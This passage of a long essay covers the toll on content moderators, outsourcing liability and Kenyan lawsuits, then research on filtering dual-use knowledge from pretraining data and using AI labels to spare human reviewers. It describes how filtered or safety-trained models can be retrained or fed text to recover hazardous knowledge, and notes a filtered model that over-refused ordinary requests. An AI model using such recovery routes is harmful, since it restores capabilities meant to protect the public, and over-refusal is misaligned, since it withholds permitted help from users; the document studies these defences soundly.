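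Moderators who have an employer also complain of ineffective wellness programmes, according to Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* (October 2026). The article describes a survey of 134 moderators from 12 African countries in which former moderators were more distressed than current ones. People may have left because they were unwell, so the survey doesn't show that symptoms worsen after the job ends. Either way, counselling that stops with the contract would miss many of those who need it most.

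### Why warnings fail to reach workers

A warning lets reviewers decline work that would be especially bad for them. For example, a survivor of abuse can turn down a task about abuse instead of discovering the subject halfway through. A warning takes only a sentence or two, but Qian's interviews with task designers show several ways it fails to reach reviewers.

Some designers didn't think a warning was necessary. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen such material online. Another thought that describing the task was enough. A third designer listed keywords such as "toxicity", which a worker could easily overlook or misread, though this designer also wrote explicit warnings. Others warned only that there "might be sensitive or controversial material", which could mean anything from a political argument to a description of torture.

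Other designers left out safeguards on purpose. Some worried that a clear warning would influence people's answers, or put off so many people that the data would take longer to collect. Prolific, a platform for online studies, lets designers select workers who have agreed to see sensitive material. One designer chose not to use this filter, which is meant to protect people who would react strongly, because the study needed those people.

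The worry that a warning will influence answers is reasonable in a study of spontaneous reactions, but it is a weak excuse in most labelling work, where knowing that a batch contains hate speech hardly stops anyone from labelling it correctly. Several designers thought warnings improved their data because prepared workers gave fuller answers, and one had noticed short, vague responses after failing to warn people properly. These are the designers' impressions, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure data quality. An experiment that randomly gave half the workers a specific warning could show whether it reduces accuracy, and by how much.

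Nobody makes designers warn workers. One designer said that failing to do so would have "no consequences" at their company, despite its guidelines. Only one described a department that checked every task before release. University ethics boards had exempted all the academics' projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

Feedback can also fail to reach the designers. One designer complained that their platform asked workers for comments only at the end of a task, so those who had quit in distress were never asked. To get around this, another designer added a feedback form that appeared when a worker tried to leave.

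A clear warning is of limited use to someone who can't afford to act on it. One designer told workers that they could leave at any time without a penalty, but anyone who left lost their pay for the task. Paying people for the part they had completed would make it easier for them to use their right to decline.

Employees of outsourcing firms tend to lack this information even earlier, when they apply for the job. Think Global Health reports that firms recruiting moderators in Africa usually advertise the job as "customer support" and don't properly explain the psychological risks. By the time new employees learn what the work involves, they may have turned down other jobs or moved to another city, which makes the work much harder to refuse.

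### How outsourcing divides responsibility

When a technology company hires an outsourcing firm, it decides what material to have reviewed and how much to pay. The firm recruits the reviewers, pays them, sets their hours and provides any counselling. If a reviewer falls ill, each company can blame something the other controlled.

Technology companies argue that they aren't the reviewers' employer. The outsourcing firm signed the employment contracts, sees its staff every day, and knows the local labour law. A customer can't supervise working conditions at every supplier, and if courts held it liable for everything a supplier did, it might stop sending work to poorer countries at all. OpenAI took this position when it said that Sama was responsible for its annotators' pay and mental health.

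Workers and their supporters reply that the technology company created the hazard and profits from its removal. According to Ngugi, The Oversight Lab argues that the present model leaves workers to pursue a contractor because they can't hold the company that benefits liable. Because of Sama's liquidation, former employees could win a judgment against it and find that it has little money left to pay them.

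Outsourcing firms also have a partial defence, since they don't choose the material and a fixed price limits what they can spend on counsellors or shorter shifts. But they are responsible for accepting that price and for what they tell applicants. Sama was also responsible for setting the annotators' productivity targets, since OpenAI said it had set none.

It seems fairest to hold each company responsible for what it controlled. The technology company would be responsible for the severity and quantity of the material, and for setting a price too low to fund safe work. The outsourcing firm would be responsible for recruitment, targets and care. Both would then have a reason to check that the work was safe. Gonzalez and Matias cite reports of technology companies paying a single contractor as much as $500 million a year for review work. A customer that large could insist on regular, independent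 measurements of reviewers' health, which Gonzalez and Matias suggest would help companies judge conditions at their contractors.

On open crowdsourcing platforms, there may be no employer to share the responsibility, and the platforms have long argued that they aren't responsible for how people use them. This leaves the responsibility with the individual designer, who may have no training in the subject and, as Qian's interviews show, often improvises.

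### The court cases

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators in the United States who said the work had given them PTSD. This is the best-known payment for this kind of harm. Because a settlement is an agreement between the parties, it doesn't establish that a technology company is legally responsible for the health of a contractor's employees, and a court in another country doesn't have to follow it.

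Former Facebook moderators in Kenya are suing both Meta and Sama, and a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of them for the case. Ngugi writes that the dispute is testing whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them.

A related case shows that the contractual distance doesn't always protect Meta. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a petition by two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, who say Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. A group of men killed one petitioner's father after Facebook posts attacked him. Meta argued that Kenyan law doesn't apply to it because it isn't registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in an American court.

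The High Court refused to dismiss the case, holding that it had jurisdiction because Facebook was operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed in December 2022. Sama, a contractor, ran that centre, so the court treated a contractor's office as enough of a presence for Meta to be sued in Kenya. Outsourcing therefore may not protect a technology company from lawsuits there.

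The ruling concerns only where Meta can be sued, not whether it did anything wrong, and the petition is about Facebook's users rather than its moderators. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the petition. If jurisdiction depends on a centre being open on the day of filing, other companies might avoid being sued there by closing their centres promptly. That would be a poor rule for illnesses that can last for years after the job. In November 2026, almost four years after the petition, the two sides were still arguing over whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

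In 2026, another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings over trauma and exploitation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or over $900,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar. One of them, identified as MAE, accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't comply. These are allegations, and no court has awarded the sum.

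Reviewers who seek damages for illness usually have to show that their work caused it. That will be difficult without records of their health before they started, which the employer is best placed to keep. A company that doesn't measure its reviewers' health is therefore harder to sue, but a court could remove that advantage by counting the missing records against the company.

### Organising for better conditions

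Workers have also tried to improve their position outside court. Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) reported that moderators who had worked on TikTok, Meta's platforms and ChatGPT were making joint demands of the technology companies. Some moderators have formed the African Content Moderators Union. A union that spans several employers suits this industry because a technology company can end a contract and take the work elsewhere, leaving a union at a single firm with nobody to bargain with.

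Some workers have become researchers. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated for Facebook in Kenya from 2021 to 2023, collected the stories of more than 15 former colleagues for a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry. Current and former moderators also helped design the survey of 134 African moderators that Think Global Health describes. Such research doesn't need an employer's permission, though it can't replace a company-wide survey.

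Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that by November 2026 more than 100 former workers in Kenya were seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions. Their government may not help them much. Gathimba argues that Kenya wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side. That is a critic's judgement, but the government does face a dilemma, because a country that strictly limits exposure to harmful material, or makes foreign customers liable, could lose the work to a country that doesn't, unless the customers accept the same rules wherever they send it.

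## Can filtering now keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Most of the reviewing described so far deals with models that have already learned harmful material. Since 2025, several research groups have instead tried to keep dual-use knowledge out of models by filtering the training corpus. The best of their filters leave a small model with almost no knowledge of the chosen subject and little measured loss in its other abilities, though it is less certain that the knowledge stays out.

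### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a corpus. The researchers compared several kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute looked for the names of dangerous items. Another checked whether a model specialised in the harmful subject predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did. The two that did best used written rules about what counts as harmful. One was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the rules as instructions, and the other was a much smaller model that Anthropic had trained on labelled examples.

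The team had no documents with known labels to test the classifiers on, so it had Claude write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to weapons. On a scale where 1 means no errors of either kind, the large model scored 0.96 and the small one 0.94. The team chose the small one because running the large model over a whole corpus would have cost too much.

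The team then removed every document that scored above a set threshold and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus. Both models in a pair got the same number of documents because the team drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool.

The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. That looks like a drop of less than a tenth. But each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and filtering can only remove the part above that:

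without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points

with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

The unfiltered model did as well as someone who knows the answers to about 12 questions in 100 and guesses the rest, and the filtered model did as well as someone who knows about 8. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the reduction could be between about 25% and 41%. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, falling at some thresholds and rising at others.

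The team also tried adding the large model as a second step after the small one. Models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained with no filter, even though the large model had scored highest in the test. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. If so, a high score on synthetic documents, including the small classifier's 0.94, is weak evidence that a filter will work. The team read samples of the flagged documents and found the flags correct, but this check can't reveal harmful documents that the classifiers missed.

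### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues worked on a narrower subject, dual-use biology, and published far more detail. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. To build their keyword list, they used a language model to extract terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with at least two of those terms counted as suspect, and a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could then check them.

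O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter used no classifier and deleted every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, a final phase with more scientific and instructional text, a classifier reviewed the suspect documents and restored those it judged harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The weak filter was their most effective version, so restoring nearly half of the suspect documents in that phase did not weaken the protection.

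The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, largely because the keyword search had already cleared more than nine in ten documents. The computing needed to screen a web-scale corpus for a single subject is therefore no longer much of an obstacle.

The filtered models scored near chance on biology questions from WMDP in the stricter of two formats, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading didn't noticeably fall. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal activity when a harmful subject comes up, did about as well, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse in the stricter format. If nobody changed the model later, a developer would have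 little reason to prefer the filter.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

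Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because a token's label depends on the words around it. "Virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, and the three words in "insert the catheter" belong together. Rathi and Radford used an existing model whose internal activity other researchers had separated into thousands of features. They picked 600 features that respond to medical text and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 features at all. This method was too slow for a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a small classifier, which labelled the rest.

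They handled the medical tokens in two ways. In one version, the model could read them but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them, so the model never saw them.

Blank markers had a far larger effect than filtering by document. With blank markers, the biggest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With filtering by document, the fraction was about 1/30. Rathi and Radford got these figures by plotting how well unfiltered models of increasing size predict medical text and finding the point that matched the filtered model. But their models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computing, so they had to extend the line below the smallest model they trained to get the 7,000 figure, which makes it uncertain. The growth of the effect with model size is more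 reliable. It occurs because unfiltered models get better at medicine as they grow, while filtered ones improve much more slowly.

Other tests also indicate that the loss was real. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine stayed about the same. On everyday health questions, an AI judge rated the answers of the models trained on token-filtered text about ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

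This kind of filter becomes much less effective with even a small increase in labeling errors, as Rathi and Radford found when they flipped some labels at random. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and deleting more data, but that also makes the model worse at everything else.

### Putting the knowledge back

The strongest argument for filtering is that its effects can survive retraining, which anyone can do to an open-weight model after release. Maini and colleagues showed that training on school mathematics was enough to undo much of a model's refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues later ran a similar test with text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more about dual-use biology than before.

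They then retrained the models on the removed subject. Earlier post-training safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such training, often far fewer. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods they were compared with.

That is a big improvement, but from a very low starting figure. The researchers note that someone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien's team expects getting that text to be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly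 harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. No one knows how much good text an attacker would need.

Rathi and Radford got a weaker result for document filters. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as one treated with a standard unlearning method. Replacing individual tokens with blanks raised this to 13 times. Rathi and Radford used a different unlearning method and measure from O'Brien's team, which may explain much of the disagreement. O'Brien's team counted correct answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns the facts in them.

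In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to keep filtered knowledge out of a model for longer. They too used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and they filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. An ordinary training step adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token more likely. Once every 50 steps, they did the reverse with text from the most medical of the removed documents, making its tokens less likely.

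The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
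| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with each increase in size. The model's general performance hardly changed, though its performance in biology fell somewhat. The protection is still slight in absolute terms. A book is roughly 100,000 tokens, so the attacker would need about twenty books instead of one, and twenty books amount to 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. On medical questions, as opposed to medical papers, the model trained on token-filtered text had caught up with DETER by the end of the retraining. Glarou and Jaggi haven't yet tried the two methods together.

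The protein study is the best test of what happens when data is easy to find. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their makers typically release the weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, excluded viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights.

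As in the language models, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for filtered ones. For all other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally. But retraining on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The relevant sequences are mostly public, so obtaining them was no obstacle. The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become substantial for much larger models.

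The delay a filter causes an attacker therefore depends less on the price of computing than on how easy the removed material is to collect. Filtering is better suited to subjects with scarce, specialised literature. For a subject with a large public database, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the data or to the model.

### Does filtering work only for knowledge?

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments by Li's and Maini's teams, in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were less safe than models trained with some of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

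They explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. Precise facts come from few documents, but a model can put an insult together from words and attitudes found in novels, news reports and court records, which no sensible filter would remove.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model that had blanks in place of medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. They think this was easier for it because it only had to distinguish the kinds of text it had been trained on from the kinds it hadn't. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models were poor at telling two branches of medicine apart, since both were equally unfamiliar. Toxic language is harder to distinguish this way, because nearly all its words also appear in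 harmless training text.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the older toxicity experiments don't support its simplest form. The strictest filter in the study by Welbl and colleagues more than halved the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation, so filtering can weaken a propensity. But it has not made the change last or made the model easier to correct afterwards.

The model's behaviour also became harder to control when researchers filtered out knowledge. In the same refusal test, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Deleting whole documents may cause this problem, whatever the documents contain.

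The studies also measured different things. O'Brien's team counted correct answers, and Maini's counted answers that complied. A model that complies with a request but gives a useless recipe would look safe on the first kind of test and unsafe on the second. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to find out whether the subject matter explains the difference in results. Researchers would have to train two models on the same corpus, with a narrow science removed for one and an equal amount of toxic text removed for the other, and then give both the same retraining and the same two tests.

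Some material can affect both a model's knowledge and its behavior. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research that describes how an AI system might deceive or sabotage its developers, in the hope that a model would then be less able and less inclined to do either. If O'Brien's hypothesis is right, filtering is more likely to reduce the ability than the inclination.

### What the tests leave out

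The most practical objection is that a filter for dangerous biology also removes useful biology. In Anthropic's experiment, an overly aggressive filter hurt performance in chemistry and biology most. O'Brien and colleagues found no such damage, and they had tried to prevent it by replacing the documents removed from the final phase of training with other scientific documents. But they tested harmless biology only at school and college level. They left out questions on virology and medical genetics because those overlapped too much with the removed subject. That was reasonable, since a lower score there could have meant either failure or success, but it left nobody measuring the loss to the people most likely to notice it, such as vaccine developers, who may get little use from a model even if it can pass a college exam.

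A developer could get round this by making two models. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer wouldn't have to train the second from scratch, because it could teach the removed material to a copy of the first. Easy retraining makes filters weak against attackers, but it would help the developer here. The developer would then have to decide whom to trust, which is no easier than with output filters.

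The models in these experiments were also small. O'Brien's had 6.9 billion weights, Rathi and Radford's had at most 1.8 billion, and Anthropic describes its own only as "medium". Three of the studies found that filtering had more effect on bigger models, but that trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. A filter also misses more in a larger corpus. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on at least 18 times as much text as O'Brien's models, so a filter with the same error rate would miss at least 18 times as much harmful text.

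Some multiple-choice questions can also be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions would score 46%, only slightly below the roughly 50% that their unfiltered models reached by the end of training. They therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and added the stricter format. Anthropic's team reported no such precaution. It also used WMDP questions both to produce the harmful documents for choosing a classifier and to measure the final result, so its filter may look better on this test than it would on another.

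Another of O'Brien's experiments suggests that even the improved questions measure more than knowledge. The team tried to strengthen its filter by training models on deliberately false biology. Scores on the dangerous subject often rose, when they should have fallen or stayed the same. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

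A more basic limit is that WMDP tests only factual knowledge. Doing harm might also take practical skill, planning and the use of tools, which the test doesn't cover. A model that scores at chance probably lacks much of the relevant knowledge, but a higher score is harder to interpret because some of the knowledge tested is harmless on its own.

### Models that can look things up

Filtering controls only what a model learns in training, and O'Brien's filtered models could still use an abstract in the prompt to answer questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. But no combination the team tried withstood someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

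O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because an attacker who can give it a search tool can also search without it. This is true of looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing when a model can read fifty papers, explain the hard parts and identify where they disagree. Models have become much better at such work since the study. Rathi and Radford offer the better reply that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives output filters and other monitors more text in which to spot the problem.

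A company that runs its model on its own computers has less reason to filter, because it already needs monitors to stop the model from using dangerous papers it finds by searching. Those monitors can probably also stop it from using papers it remembers. Filtering then serves as a second barrier if the monitors fail or somebody steals the weights. Whether that is worth the scientific knowledge the model loses depends on how well the monitors work.

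The makers of open-weight models can't rely on monitors, so filtering matters much more to them, but it still isn't enough. O'Brien, who led the best-known study in favour of filtering, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that attackers can retrain a filtered model or supply the missing text. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

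### What developers disclose

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data for harmful content. None of them, including Google in its report on the Gemma models, had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

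OpenAI has been the most specific about this. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote in the document accompanying its 2025 open-weight model that it filtered the data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

OpenAI's September 2026 summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra is vaguer. OpenAI says it filtered the data for "quality and safety", and lists keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers as possible ways of removing illegal content. The summary doesn't mention dual-use knowledge. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment partly to the composition of its pre-training data, but alignment concerns how the model tends to behave rather than what it knows. For dual-use risks, the overview describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

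Anthropic published the 2025 experiment but says little about filtering in its products. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", which could mean a filter for weapons knowledge or one for spam. The two models share the same weights, so Anthropic has not adopted the arrangement in which the public gets a model trained on less data.

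Developers of specialised biological models are more open about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Because the developers disclose these exclusions, outsiders can test whether they worked.

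European law has made the large developers publish a little more. Under the template described in Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, companies must summarise their training data and explain how they detect and remove illegal content. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to check that they comply, though the European Commission won't audit the data itself. But most dual-use science is legal to publish, so a developer can meet this requirement without saying whether it filters that science.

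## Can AI be made safe without exposing people to harmful material?

People have had to read harmful text both to filter training data and to correct models later, and the labels from Nairobi were used for both. Developers can reduce this reading by training smaller models on carefully chosen data, having AI write or label the examples for filters, or having AI judge a model's answers, but none of these methods has eliminated it so far.

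### Smaller models on curated data

Karen Hao, the journalist who interviewed labellers in Kenya, argues that traumatic review serves only one way of building AI, in which a company trains a huge general-purpose model on whatever it can collect and then needs people to help clean up its outputs. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, she says that countries other than the US and China shouldn't copy this approach. She prefers smaller, specialised models developed with the people who will use them.

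One of her examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that had decades of recordings in te reo Māori. It built a speech recognition tool to transcribe them so that learners could hear how their elders spoke. It consulted the community throughout and promised not to give the recordings to large technology companies. Hao also cites models that forecast energy demand or help to run electricity grids. A model that forecasts demand can't produce abusive text, so nobody has to read descriptions of abuse to make it safe.

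But such tools do only the job they were built for, so they can't replace a chatbot that explains a medical letter, fixes a program and translates a contract. Much of the demand is for general-purpose models like that. These models are also now taking over some of the reviewing, so a developer who gave them up would lose one of the better ways of sparing reviewers.

Curated data alone does not make a small model safe. If the model can write freely, somebody still has to test what it writes. In Welbl's experiments, even the model trained on the most strictly filtered corpus wrote some toxic continuations. For reviewers, whether a model produces open-ended text matters more than its size.

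Someone must also check the curated data, because even well-written books can be profane or sexual, as Longpre's team found. Still, checking a mostly clean collection is much easier on people than labelling examples for a filter. If 0.1% of the documents are harmful, a person who reads 2,000 of them will see about two harmful ones, compared with about 800 in 2,000 of the samples OpenAI selected for its moderation classifier. Hao's alternative would therefore spare people a great deal of exposure wherever a narrow tool is enough, which is probably more often than the large developers suggest.

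### Filters built with few human labels

Developers who want general-purpose models can still have AI do most of the labelling. GPT-4o labelled three million web pages for Mendu's team, which would have taken people 25,000 hours at 30 seconds a page. At the same speed, the two experts who labelled pages to check its work would have needed about four hours each.

Using no real pages at all is riskier. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier's score on documents written by Claude was a poor predictor of its performance on a real corpus, so somebody has to read real pages to find out whether a filter works on them.

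The number of documents people need to read depends on how rare the harmful material is. If a person reads *n* random documents from a filtered corpus and finds nothing harmful, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 3/*n*. Reading 3,000 documents takes 25 hours and can show that less than 0.1% of the corpus is harmful, but a corpus of a billion documents could still contain almost a million harmful ones. To show that the share is below one in a million, people would have to read three million documents, more than 12 years' work for one person. Sampling is therefore a good way to check for common material such as pornography, but it is unlikely to find a few pages about a pathogen.

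This kind of check is fairly harmless to the reader, because nearly everything in the sample is ordinary. But a developer also needs to know what the filter removed by mistake, so somebody has to read the removed pages. The more accurate the filter, the larger the share of those pages that are harmful.

### Letting models curate their own corpus

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2025) proposes repeating the filtering with a new model each time. The developer trains a model on the corpus, has it score every document against written principles, and removes those that score at or above a threshold. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining documents and repeats the process. People would read only a sample of the final corpus. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter the data for Llama 3, which amounts to one round, but nobody has tested a long series.

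Young's argument is entirely theoretical. Each round can only remove documents from a finite corpus, so the corpus must eventually stop changing. At that point, the model trained on the corpus approves every document in it. This offers limited reassurance, because the proof also allows the process to stop at a tiny or empty corpus.

The more useful claim is about speed. If each round removes a fraction *p* of the remaining harmful material, the share left after *n* rounds is

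(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each round removed 80% of the remaining harmful material (*p* = 0.8), three rounds would leave less than 1%. Young accepts that later rounds would probably catch less, and gives an example in which the first round removes 80% and the second removes half of the rest, leaving 10%. But the second round will catch little if the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one. If both miss the same polite expressions of contempt, repeating the process won't remove them.

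A model trained on cleaner text might also be worse at judging harmful text, as Longpre's filtered models were at identifying toxic language. Young acknowledges the risk but suggests that overtly harmful text would stand out to such a model because it looks unlike the training data. Rathi and Radford's refusal test gives this a little support, because unfamiliarity seemed to help their filtered models pick out health questions. But a filter that reacts to unfamiliarity might also remove harmless text in a dialect the model has rarely seen.

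Young also offers a bound on how much useful text the process would cost:

share of useful documents kept ≥ 1 − *S* × (*B* / *U*)

Here *S* is the share of harmful documents removed, *U* is the number of useful documents, and *B* is the number that are both useful and harmful. If 1% of useful documents are also harmful, the bound implies that removing all the harmful documents will remove at most 1% of the useful ones. This would be true of a filter with no false positives. Young is wrong to state that it is true of any corpus, because an empty corpus has lost all its useful documents along with the harmful ones. When harmful documents are rare, most of what a filter removes may be harmless, and the bound doesn't count that loss.

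The idea is still worth trying. Young suggests using a medium-sized model and five to ten rounds, and a record of which documents each model rejected would show how the models' judgement changed from round to round. But even a successful series wouldn't prevent harm that comes from combining documents. A chemistry textbook and a hardware catalogue may each be harmless alone, and a person who reads them one at a time won't notice the harm they could enable together.

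### Constitutional AI

AI can also judge a model's answers, a task that has accounted for most of the reading annotators do in post-training. The best-known early method is Anthropic's, which Bai and colleagues described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", so that they could train a model to be harmless without asking people to label which answers were harmful.

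Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, but that would often help with harmful requests too. Suppose a user asks it for insults about an ethnic group, and it writes some. A program picks one of the principles at random and asks the model to use it to criticise its own answer. The model might write that the answer demeans people for their origin. The program then asks it to rewrite the answer, and this time the model declines the request and explains why. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, Anthropic trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

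In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose the one that better fit a given principle. These choices replaced the annotators' rankings for harmlessness. Anthropic combined the model's choices with human rankings for helpfulness to train a reward model, which it then used for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

In Anthropic's tests, crowdworkers judged the resulting model to be more harmless than one trained on human rankings for both qualities, and it was less evasive. But people still wrote about 42,000 of the roughly 180,000 harmful requests and compared the finished models' answers. The judging model also had to recognize insults, which it had learned to do from broad training data. AI feedback may therefore work less well for a developer who has filtered out all the toxic text.

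Developers now routinely use AI judges, as Reflection AI did for Beam, but companies such as Anthropic still use crowdworkers too. Some of the remaining human work is grim. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, quotes a man who tested safeguards for Meta and spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". Using an AI judge to score the answers doesn't help the person who has to think up the requests.

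### Human and AI labels for hate speech

If AI labels were much worse than human ones, using them to spare annotators from harmful material would make models less safe. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared the two on the difficult task of identifying hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, which requires distinguishing attacks on immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

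The researchers collected about 278,000 comments from the accounts of six political parties, and a language model picked out 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled them all. The crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile if it did both.

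The team then trained four small language models as classifiers on either human or AI labels, repeating each training run ten times. They tested the classifiers on comments that at least three crowdworkers had labelled. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and combine how many comments of each kind a classifier finds with how often its labels are correct. Hostile and harmless comments count equally.

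| Small model trained as a classifier | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 AI labels ($4) | 24,774 AI labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

When the researchers used equal numbers of human and AI labels, the AI labels gave clearly better results for one model and about equally good results for the rest. Most of the AI labels' advantage came from their lower price, which let the researchers use more than six times as many. Even then, human labels gave better results for german-bert. The full set of labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, gave results about as good as those from human labels.

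The AI also needed a well-designed task. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 a single overall question, the crowdworkers agreed with only 49% of its "hostile" labels. With two separate questions, they agreed with 61%. Agreement among the human annotators had also been very low in an early trial that used one question.

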